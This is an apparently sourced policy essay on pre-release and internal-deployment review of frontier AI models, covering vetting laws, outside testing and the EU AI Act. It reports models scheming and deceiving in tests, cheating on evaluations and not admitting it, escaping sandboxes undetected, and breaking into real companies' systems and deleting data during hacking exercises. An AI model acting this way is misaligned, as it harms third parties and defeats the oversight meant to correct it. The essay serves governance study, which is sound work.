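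Supporters of legislation answer that officials can already punish companies without it. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic without a licensing law, and the administration used export controls against the company in June. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes such improvised control as what happens "in the absence of actual regulation". In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026), a prominent opponent of vetting, considers an FDA-style process deeply flawed but finds the administration's informal one worse in some ways, because an established agency must give reasons and allow appeals. Londoño wants Congress to pass a statute with clear limits. The risk of abuse is thus a very strong argument against unexplained discretion but a weaker one against a narrow power with published criteria and a right of appeal, though officials could still misuse such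 a power.

### Disclosure, liability and voluntary testing

Anthropic tested Mythos and held it back, though no law required it to do either. Lyons treats this as evidence that companies have commercial and reputational reasons to police themselves, and expects lawsuits to strengthen those reasons. Each case would show which design choices cause injury, and the results could lead to industry standards. Castro would give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with developers.

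Ball would go further than either. He suggests making the states' disclosure laws federal and having private bodies, perhaps licensed by the government, audit whether developers follow their own safety plans. Governments could require certification or reward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, had already argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. These audits would count as external safety review and could also cover internal use, but no release would have to wait for one.

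How well these measures replace approval depends largely on liability, the least certain of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice, and that many companies may share responsibility for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a frontier developer's proposals, says liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", is what would give the other duties consequences. Yet Ball suggests a safe harbor from liability as one reward for certification, which would weaken those consequences if it were broad. Another Just Security article accuses the industry of telling legislators that existing law is enough and then telling courts that the same law does not apply to AI.

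Voluntary testing can be thorough, but the developer still controls what the public learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see a large amount of internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

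### Ball and Frazier's voluntary proposal

On 5 May 2026, as the White House weighed its plan, Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier published a detailed alternative, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026). They begin with the president's legal authority to compel vetting, which they think probably doesn't exist. They dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 as possible sources of that authority because both would require stretched readings that courts would be unlikely to accept.

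The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a more serious candidate, because President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require AI testing. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize defense contracts. Title III offers incentives, such as loans, to produce critical materials. Title VII lets the government gather information from industry, including by inspecting books and records, but the usual purpose is to find weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model does not fit neatly under any of these powers. Their objection concerns what a president can do alone, and Congress could remove it by passing a law.

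Under their alternative, a developer with a model that has "materially new capabilities" would share it with CAISI two or three weeks before general release. CAISI would test the model's cyber skills using publicly disclosed evaluations. If it found a threat to critical infrastructure, governments or private organizations, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend computer networks. CISA's director could then draw on an existing fund to help possible victims find and fix their weaknesses. The proposal includes no power to stop the launch.

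CISA's part may be harder to carry out than the proposal implies. To release the money, the director must find that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier argue that mass release of a model like Mythos would probably count as significant. They cite UK AISI's finding that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step network attack that would take people 20 hours. But a general rise in attackers' abilities is not obviously a specific incident, and its timing may be unclear.

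Supporters of voluntary federal testing expect developers to agree to it mainly out of self-interest. No company wants news reports that it skipped testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, or claims that its new model corrupted an election. A short, fixed test is also better for a developer than a compulsory system, and cooperating makes a compulsory system less likely. That incentive works only while compulsion remains a real possibility, so a developer would have less reason to agree if it thought Congress would never act. A developer racing a rival to launch would also have less reason to agree.

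### Declining review as a legitimate choice

If approval before release is a bad rule, a developer does nothing wrong by acting as though no such rule existed, and saying that it "avoids" review wrongly implies that it had a duty to seek approval. A developer may decline an optional test to protect trade secrets or because it does not trust an agency to prevent leaks. Ball and Frazier take the risk of leaks seriously and want CISA to handle model information as carefully as it handles researchers' reports of software flaws. A developer may publish weights so that anyone can study and improve its model. It may also lobby for one national rule because it would rather comply with one law than several, and the Constitution protects its right to petition the government.

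That defense is weaker for people who also argue that voluntary testing and disclosure make approval unnecessary, because their argument depends on developers testing and disclosing. A single refusal may do little damage, but if the leading companies all refused, or won a national law that ended disclosure duties without replacing them, the alternative to approval would largely disappear. The defense also doesn't cover deception, such as agreeing to a test and then giving the testers a different model from the one on sale.

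## What outside testing finds and misses

How much the public loses when a model goes unreviewed depends on what the review would have achieved. Outside testing can find a fault in a model, change what the developer releases or when, and give the public information it would not otherwise have. A test may do only one of these. For example, testers can find a serious fault that the developer ignores, or publish a useful measurement of a model that has no fault.

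How often outside testing prevents harm depends partly on how many faults the developer would have missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of Larkfield's models have a serious fault and outside testers find half of those faults. Larkfield's own staff would have missed 40% of the faults the testers find, and the company fixes three-quarters of those before they hurt anyone. Outside testing then prevents harm from 3% of models (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75). If Larkfield's staff would have missed 90%, the figure rises to nearly 7%. Published cases give good evidence that outside testers find faults, but very little evidence of what the developer would have missed without them.

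### Faults that developers repaired

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one of the clearest cases of outside testing leading to a repair. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker, in certain circumstances, control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but later found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

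The repair was fast, but it came after launch, so the finding protected users without affecting the decision to release. The case also shows how much a result can depend on persistence, since CAISI would have reported nothing serious if it had stopped at its first conclusion.

UK AISI did more in-depth work with OpenAI, attacking its safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, enforce its policies differently or retrain its filters. By the end, UK AISI could still get past the full set of safeguards,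 but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings.

Because this work started two months before the first launch, some of the improvements probably reached users on the first day. The work is therefore good evidence that outsiders can change what a company releases. However, UK AISI had help that no criminal would have, so some of the faults it found might never have mattered in practice. OpenAI also chose which collaboration to write about. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, credits the testing with concrete security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it cites the companies' own posts.

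In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, either to customers or inside the company, because it had schemed and deceived at high rates in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card that May and released a later version. It attributed much of the behavior to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which further training had reduced.

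It is unclear whether Apollo's objection stopped the release. Anthropic also wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen, so it might have retrained the model anyway. The benefit to the public is clearer, because readers learned that an outside tester had objected to a version of the model, which a company has little reason to disclose voluntarily.

### Measuring a dangerous skill

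UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 measured hacking skill instead of looking for a defect. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

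Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, though it got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers. Neither simulation had active defenders or penalized the model for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Anthropic then gave UK AISI a newer version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the second simulation in three of ten. No model had finished the second simulation before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

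Ten attempts are too few to show much on their own. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of finishing the first attack, a gap of three or more successes would still appear about one time in four. The success on the second simulation makes it more likely that the later version really improved. UK AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what the best AI can do. A report on an early version may understate the abilities of the model customers receive, even if the product's name stays the same.

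Neither post describes Anthropic changing anything because of these results, and the company was already restricting access to Mythos. The results were valuable because they informed people outside the company, who may suspect marketing when a developer announces that its model is too dangerous for general release. UK AISI's figures gave them independent grounds for taking the claim seriously.

### When the test itself goes wrong

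In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations during its cyber tests. It disclosed the incident in early August. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, put the total at 19 actions by agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reported that models from both companies had deceived people.

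*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). UK AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately allowed it internet access. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted, while Anthropic writes that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both may be right, since people can be targeted by an attack that fails.

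The incident revealed behaviour that a score for hacking skill would have missed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test with simulated targets in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5. In September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

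The best-documented change was to UK AISI's own testing practice. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It was able to resume most testing by 1 October.

Turning off a model's safeguards for testers makes an accident more dangerous, which complicates the argument for deeper access. A law that required testing without safeguards would also have to ensure that evaluators could contain the models, which would raise costs in a field already short of staff.

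### Tests that models have outgrown

A tester can conclude that a model lacks a dangerous skill only if the model fails a task that requires it. A benchmark is saturated once the leading models pass nearly every task in it. It can then show that these models are at least as capable as its hardest task requires, but not how much more they can do.

UK AISI's main set of cyber tasks had nearly reached this point by May 2026. UK AISI used the set to measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of expert work, that the model can complete at a given success rate, in this case 80%. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks were estimated at eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once UK AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process.

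UK AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare new models with old ones, and because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a time horizon. But results under this limit understate what the models can do. In the network simulations, UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that point.

Harder tasks are expensive because someone has to establish how hard they are. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing specialists on 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than $1 million. With two people per task, the work would take 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours. That figure excludes the cost of designing the tasks, but the $1 million already exceeds Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire basic audit.

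Testing also becomes more expensive as models improve. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If testers lengthened their tasks at that rate and kept the number of tasks and the hourly pay constant, the cost of timing people on them would grow about sixfold each year. Testers could save money by timing fewer people, but then they would know less about how hard the tasks were. UK AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

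In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues warned that capabilities were becoming harder to measure, a problem AI has not yet solved. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

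Testers must also check that a model passed without cheating, which UK AISI defines as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found in July 2026 that every model it had examined for cheating sometimes attempted it. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

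UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, and as far as it knows, cheating has not inflated its published scores. This review takes time and cannot always make a result reliable. UK AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models that suspect a test

A model might behave better than usual if it knows it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on tests of models before their release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

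A model can consider that it might be being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring whether this awareness affects behavior. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge model scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped the audited model's actions. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked that awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether the choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

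Contrary to expectation, models may behave worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation or a wrong one shifted results substantially, in opposite directions.

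So a model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave better in it. In the UK AISI incident, for example, Mythos 5 often attacked after reasoning that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. But Hsu and Arnesen's results cover one kind of safety test, and they don't rule out that a model behaves well only when it suspects someone is watching. To check for that, outside testers would need records of real use, which the developer holds.

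Testers have relied partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. When METR reviewed GPT-5 before its 2025 release, it concluded, partly from an automated reading of this text, that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

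Models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to their thinking. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. UK AISI also had models try to leave a restricted computing environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the runs it attempted, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes came to about 16% of all runs. The tested version also had its safeguards off.

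In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team expected. UK AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But a test that finds no misbehavior is now weaker evidence than it would have been two years ago.

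### A record that could settle the dispute

The public sees only part of what testers find. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Up to that month, the titles and summaries of posts on UK AISI's blog named only five models it had tested, although the full posts may discuss more. Some secrecy is sensible, because details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But outsiders cannot tell from the published successes how often testing finds nothing, or how often developers ignore what it finds.

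Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's October 2026 assessment of the company. As a partial remedy, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know where they are relying on METR's word. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A useful record would cover every outside test over a few years, including those that found nothing. For each test, it would give the exact version tested, the access and time the testers had, how serious each fault was, and what the developer changed and when. It would also list serious faults discovered after release, to show what both the testers and the developer had missed.

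Most importantly, the record would separate faults the outsiders discovered from those the developer already knew about. The developer could give a third party a sealed list of known faults before seeing the outsiders' report. Suppose the developer lists 30 faults, the outsiders report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The outsiders then found 8 faults the developer had missed, or 40% of those they reported. Existing accounts don't show how likely a fault reported by outsiders is to be new to the developer.

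The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults nobody found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from the number of animals they catch twice. The outsiders found 12 of Larkfield's 30 faults, or 40%. If they found 40% of all faults, their 20 imply a total of about 50. The two groups found 38 between them, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups are more likely to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones.

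If such records showed that outsiders rarely found serious faults the developer had missed, skipping a test would reduce safety only slightly, and the main argument for compulsory testing would be the public's interest in knowing. If outsiders often found such faults and developers fixed them before launch, each skipped test would measurably reduce safety. If outsiders found the faults but developers launched without fixing them, more testing would do little good unless someone had the power to act on the results.

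## Whether review should begin before internal use

Most outside testing happens in the weeks around a model's release. By then, the developer's own staff may have worked with the model for months. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and four months later only selected partners outside the company had access to it.

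Developers have long tested products by using them internally. With frontier models, people disagree about whether an outsider should examine a model before its developer relies on it for serious work.

### Models that never reach a trigger

Suppose Larkfield had cancelled both its April handover and its July release. From March, its model writes most of the company's code, runs experiments and helps train a successor. No third party receives the model, so it never counts as deployed under the three state laws, and Larkfield never has to publish a report on it. A year later, the company retires the model and releases the successor. Outside testers can examine the successor but not the model that helped build it.

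Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz guesses in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 could be specialized for internal tasks, or too capable or dangerous to release.

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep a model in-house. By late 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI generated about 90% of the company's code and that Claude played a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Altman had set OpenAI the goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Kwon and Casper, who collected these statements, argue that the first company to automate its research would gain a compounding advantage. That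 company might earn more from using its best model than from selling it.

### How internal versions differ

Customers normally get a model that refuses harmful requests and has filters and narrow permissions. Kwon and Casper describe how developers relax these limits for their own staff. Researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also read the company's private code and write experimental code. Some employees can also rewrite the standing instructions that shape its behavior, so one malicious or careless person could cause it to do harm.

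There are good reasons for turning off some safeguards for internal use. The company knows who its employees are and controls the environment they work in. A filter that blocks questions about viruses also makes it harder to measure what the model knows about them. But safeguards can stay off for longer, and for more people, than any test requires. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over 11 months ending in April 2026.

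A test of the public version is weak evidence about the internal one, because the same weights can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with write access to the company's training code. Reviewers of internal use have to examine the model's permissions and the monitoring around it as well as the model itself.

### The case for an earlier trigger

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that developers were wrong to model AI safety testing on product safety testing. Crash tests and drug trials protect a product's users, so it makes sense to finish them before sale, but a powerful model can harm people who never use it while it is still inside the company. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before deployment.

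METR described three dangers that can arise before a model is released. Thieves could steal the weights. Employees could misuse the model without the public knowing it exists. The model could also pursue goals its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of these. Theft is especially hard to undo. A company can stop selling or using a model at any time, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist.

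METR wanted to keep pre-release testing, which it called probably necessary. It also wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training, to secure the weights before building anything stronger, and at a minimum to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It wanted independent experts to scrutinize these measures.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, went further in a July 2026 post that Axios quoted. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Hobbhahn wrote, because a capable model with bad goals would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators now want outside testing while a model is still in training. METR and Apollo Research would both get more work if this were required, but events that same month provided evidence that does not depend on their judgment.

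### Harm during internal testing

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. The company reported the breach to law enforcement but did not know who had carried it out. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

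OpenAI (2026) explained that its staff were testing the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, both with reduced refusals, when the models got out of the test environment and took the answers from Hugging Face's database. The models also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype, which it has since deactivated, so a review triggered by release would never have covered it.

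OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records two days later. Anthropic found three incidents in July and a fourth in August, and Anthropic published an assessment of them in September. They are separate from UK AISI's testing incident. Staff had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The results were as follows:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
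- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties, then stopped when it realized they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually carried on, so the good ending may have been luck.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026. Anthropic did not discover this until August, about seven months later.

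These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone outside the company has access to it. They are weaker evidence that earlier outside testing would have helped. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe, and UK AISI had a similar accident in its tests. Testing a model earlier, with its safeguards off, also means an accident could happen sooner.

Reviewing the test environments looks more promising. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated from the internet. An outside inspector could check that isolation, and the alarms around it, without running the model. The alarms need checking too. According to a September letter to Anthropic from Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that an internal team had noticed unauthorized communication by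 its models in late May, but that nobody escalated it.

The incidents also provide little evidence about everyday internal work. In every case, staff had given the model a hacking exercise, and Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely to arise in ordinary use. The incidents don't show whether a model that spends months editing code and running experiments causes subtler damage, which is harder to determine because there may be no victim to report it.

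### Public consequences without an accident

An unreleased model can also affect the public through what it discovers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards do not share the weaknesses. The companies reported the findings to the US government, which on 2 December called for a faster move to those standards. Both companies are bringing forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

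This is a good argument for testing models early. The companies found the weaknesses before release because they looked for them, and this gave defenders time. It also depended on both developers choosing to look and to disclose what they found. A duty to notify the government of such findings would also bind a less cooperative company.

For a time, however, a small number of people at two companies and in one government held knowledge that affected almost everyone who uses the internet. The companies are withholding their exact discovery dates as well as their methods, so outsiders cannot work out how long this lasted. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, thereby acknowledging that staff access needs limits too.

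### Why a check at release can make things worse

A June 2026 post on AI Futures Notes, a side blog of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, accepts that the danger lies in internal use. It describes a hypothetical model that automates its developer's research and builds a more capable successor. If the first model has bad goals, it can pass them on. By the time an outsider tests the successor for release, it may be good at appearing safe, and the company may be under great pressure to launch it.

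Delaying public release also leaves outsiders with less understanding of what AI can do and concentrates power in the company that has the best model. The post advises against delaying release unless development and internal use slow down too. It lists the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the measures that could widen the gap between internal use and public release.

On Larkfield's original schedule, the company starts using its model internally in March and publishes it in July, a gap of four months. A 30-day review before publication pushes that date to August and widens the gap to five months. A 30-day review before internal use delays both dates by a month, so the gap stays at four months.

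The post also gives reasons to doubt its own advice. Delaying release probably reduces misuse by criminals in the short term. Release also lets rivals use a model for their own research or train on its outputs, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing early. The author is "far from confident" about the balance. Still, the author suggests in a footnote that models that can nearly automate AI research should go to the public before the developer uses them for that research, the reverse of the usual order. No law in force comes close to requiring this, and early release would be reckless for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

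The case for review before internal use depends on how much internal models contribute to building their successors. If the models only save programmers some time, waiting a few more weeks for review does little harm, and a check at release still catches most problems. If the models do most of the research, a check at release comes after the important decisions. Helen Toner's worry about barriers to release also depends on how much internal models contribute.

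In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. It announced this alongside a delay to its next training run. The wait is well placed because it holds back the use that could speed up the next model, but it is not itself a review. Even the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes a few weeks, so 14 days would be enough only for evaluators who already knew the company's systems.

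*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation include embedded evaluators with access like an employee's and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for an international agreement.

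### Leaving room for research

The main objection to earlier review is that researchers have to run a model to learn about it, including how well it can hack and whether it lies. If a regulator had to approve each new version before anyone could run it, a safety team might wait weeks to test a fix. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a badly written rule could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

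This objection is convincing against a rule that no one may run a model before an outsider approves it, but much weaker against a rule that applies when the company gives a model power over things that matter. A researcher who questions a new model on an isolated computer is experimenting, but a company that lets the same model change production code, or start training runs without a person's approval, has begun to depend on it.

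One option that Kwon and Casper describe would base the decision on whether a system does work the organization relies on, reaches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This test considers the right factors, but a regulator would have to trust the company's answers. They also discuss limiting the total computing power a model may use in operation before review. That limit would be easier to check and harder to evade, but under it a million harmless meeting summaries would count for more than one dangerous training run.

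### What current laws require

Kwon and Casper look for three gaps in frontier AI law: a law may not make clear whether it covers internal use, it may require only a one-time assessment of a system that keeps changing, and the regulator may have no way to find out which internal systems exist. The paper examines two enacted state laws, the EU's rules and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The table gives the findings as of January 2026.

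| Law | Does internal use count? | When must the developer reassess? | What does the regulator learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, but open to dispute | When the developer has reason to think its safety case no longer holds | A high-level safety framework and serious incidents; detailed model reports only for models on the market |
| California SB 53 | Yes, though a key term has no definition | Quarterly summaries, a yearly review of the safety framework, and changes that the developer itself defines as substantial | Confidential summaries; critical incidents within 15 days |
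| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Confidential summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours; a register of large developers |
| Federal AIREA (proposed) | The duty to share materials may cover it; the ban on deployment does not | Before release | Code, training data and weights on request |

AIREA shows how the gaps reinforce each other. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, deeper access than any of the other laws provide. But the bill defines deployment as making a system available "outside the custody of the developer", and its main sanction is a ban on deployment by companies that do not comply. That ban would not affect a company that never released its model. The department would also need to know that the model existed before it could demand access.

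Timing is a problem for every law in the table. Suppose, with invented figures, that Larkfield assesses its model in January, when it succeeds at a hazardous task 30% of the time. The company then makes 60 small updates, each of which raises that success rate by 1% of its previous value. No single update seems worth reporting, but together they multiply the rate by 1.01⁶⁰ ≈ 1.82, to about 55%. Under the EU Code and both state laws, Larkfield largely decides for itself whether it must make a new disclosure.

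### Four ways to bring internal use under the EU Act

The AI Act doesn't explicitly mention internal deployment, but Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, finds four passages that could cover it. These passages rely on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system. An AI system is a model combined with the software that lets people use it or lets it act.

The Act applies to developers that put AI systems into service, and its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". On the most direct reading, a company that gives an internal system to its staff in Dublin seems to fit this definition.

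A second reading extends "placing on the market" to cover use in the developer's own business. In support, Pistillo cites European Commission guidelines that list using a general-purpose model for "internal processes" as an example of market placement. But Pistillo doubts that "placing on the market" ordinarily means something so broad, and the reading would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

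The Act also applies to "deployers" in the Union, which it defines as anyone using an AI system under their own authority. That could include a developer's European office even if the system came from California. Finally, the Act covers systems outside the Union if their output is used there. If Larkfield's internal model designed an experiment in California and Larkfield's researchers in Paris used the design, the Act might apply to the company even if the model never ran in Europe.

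All four readings concern systems, but the Act's toughest rules concern general-purpose models. Those rules apply once a developer places a model on the market, and they don't mention putting it into service. Pistillo responds by citing Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model can do little useful work without surrounding software, so nearly every important internal model would qualify.

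The best counterargument comes from the same recital, in a passage Pistillo quotes in a footnote. It states that the duties should not apply to a developer's own model when it serves "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and does not affect people's rights. Larkfield could argue that a research assistant for its own staff clearly falls under this exception. The AI Office could answer that a model which helps build Larkfield's next product is essential to providing it. Both arguments are reasonable, and a recital can guide how a law is read but cannot override its articles.

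### The research exception

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a developer has built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If this exemption covered the automation of AI research, the Act would not apply to the most consequential internal use of AI.

Pistillo thinks the exception is narrow. The word "sole" excludes a model with several purposes, and another recital contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a system is in service. To tell the two apart, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, the exception would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that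 they can study deception, but not a system that speeds up work on the company's next commercial model.

The analogy gives sensible answers in these easy cases, but AI research has no unit like the tonne for measuring its scale. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes the memorandum, concedes that the Commission might accept research on the scale of the CERN particle collider as scientific. EU privacy law also weighs against the analogy, since one of its recitals treats "scientific research" as a broad term that includes technological development and privately funded work.

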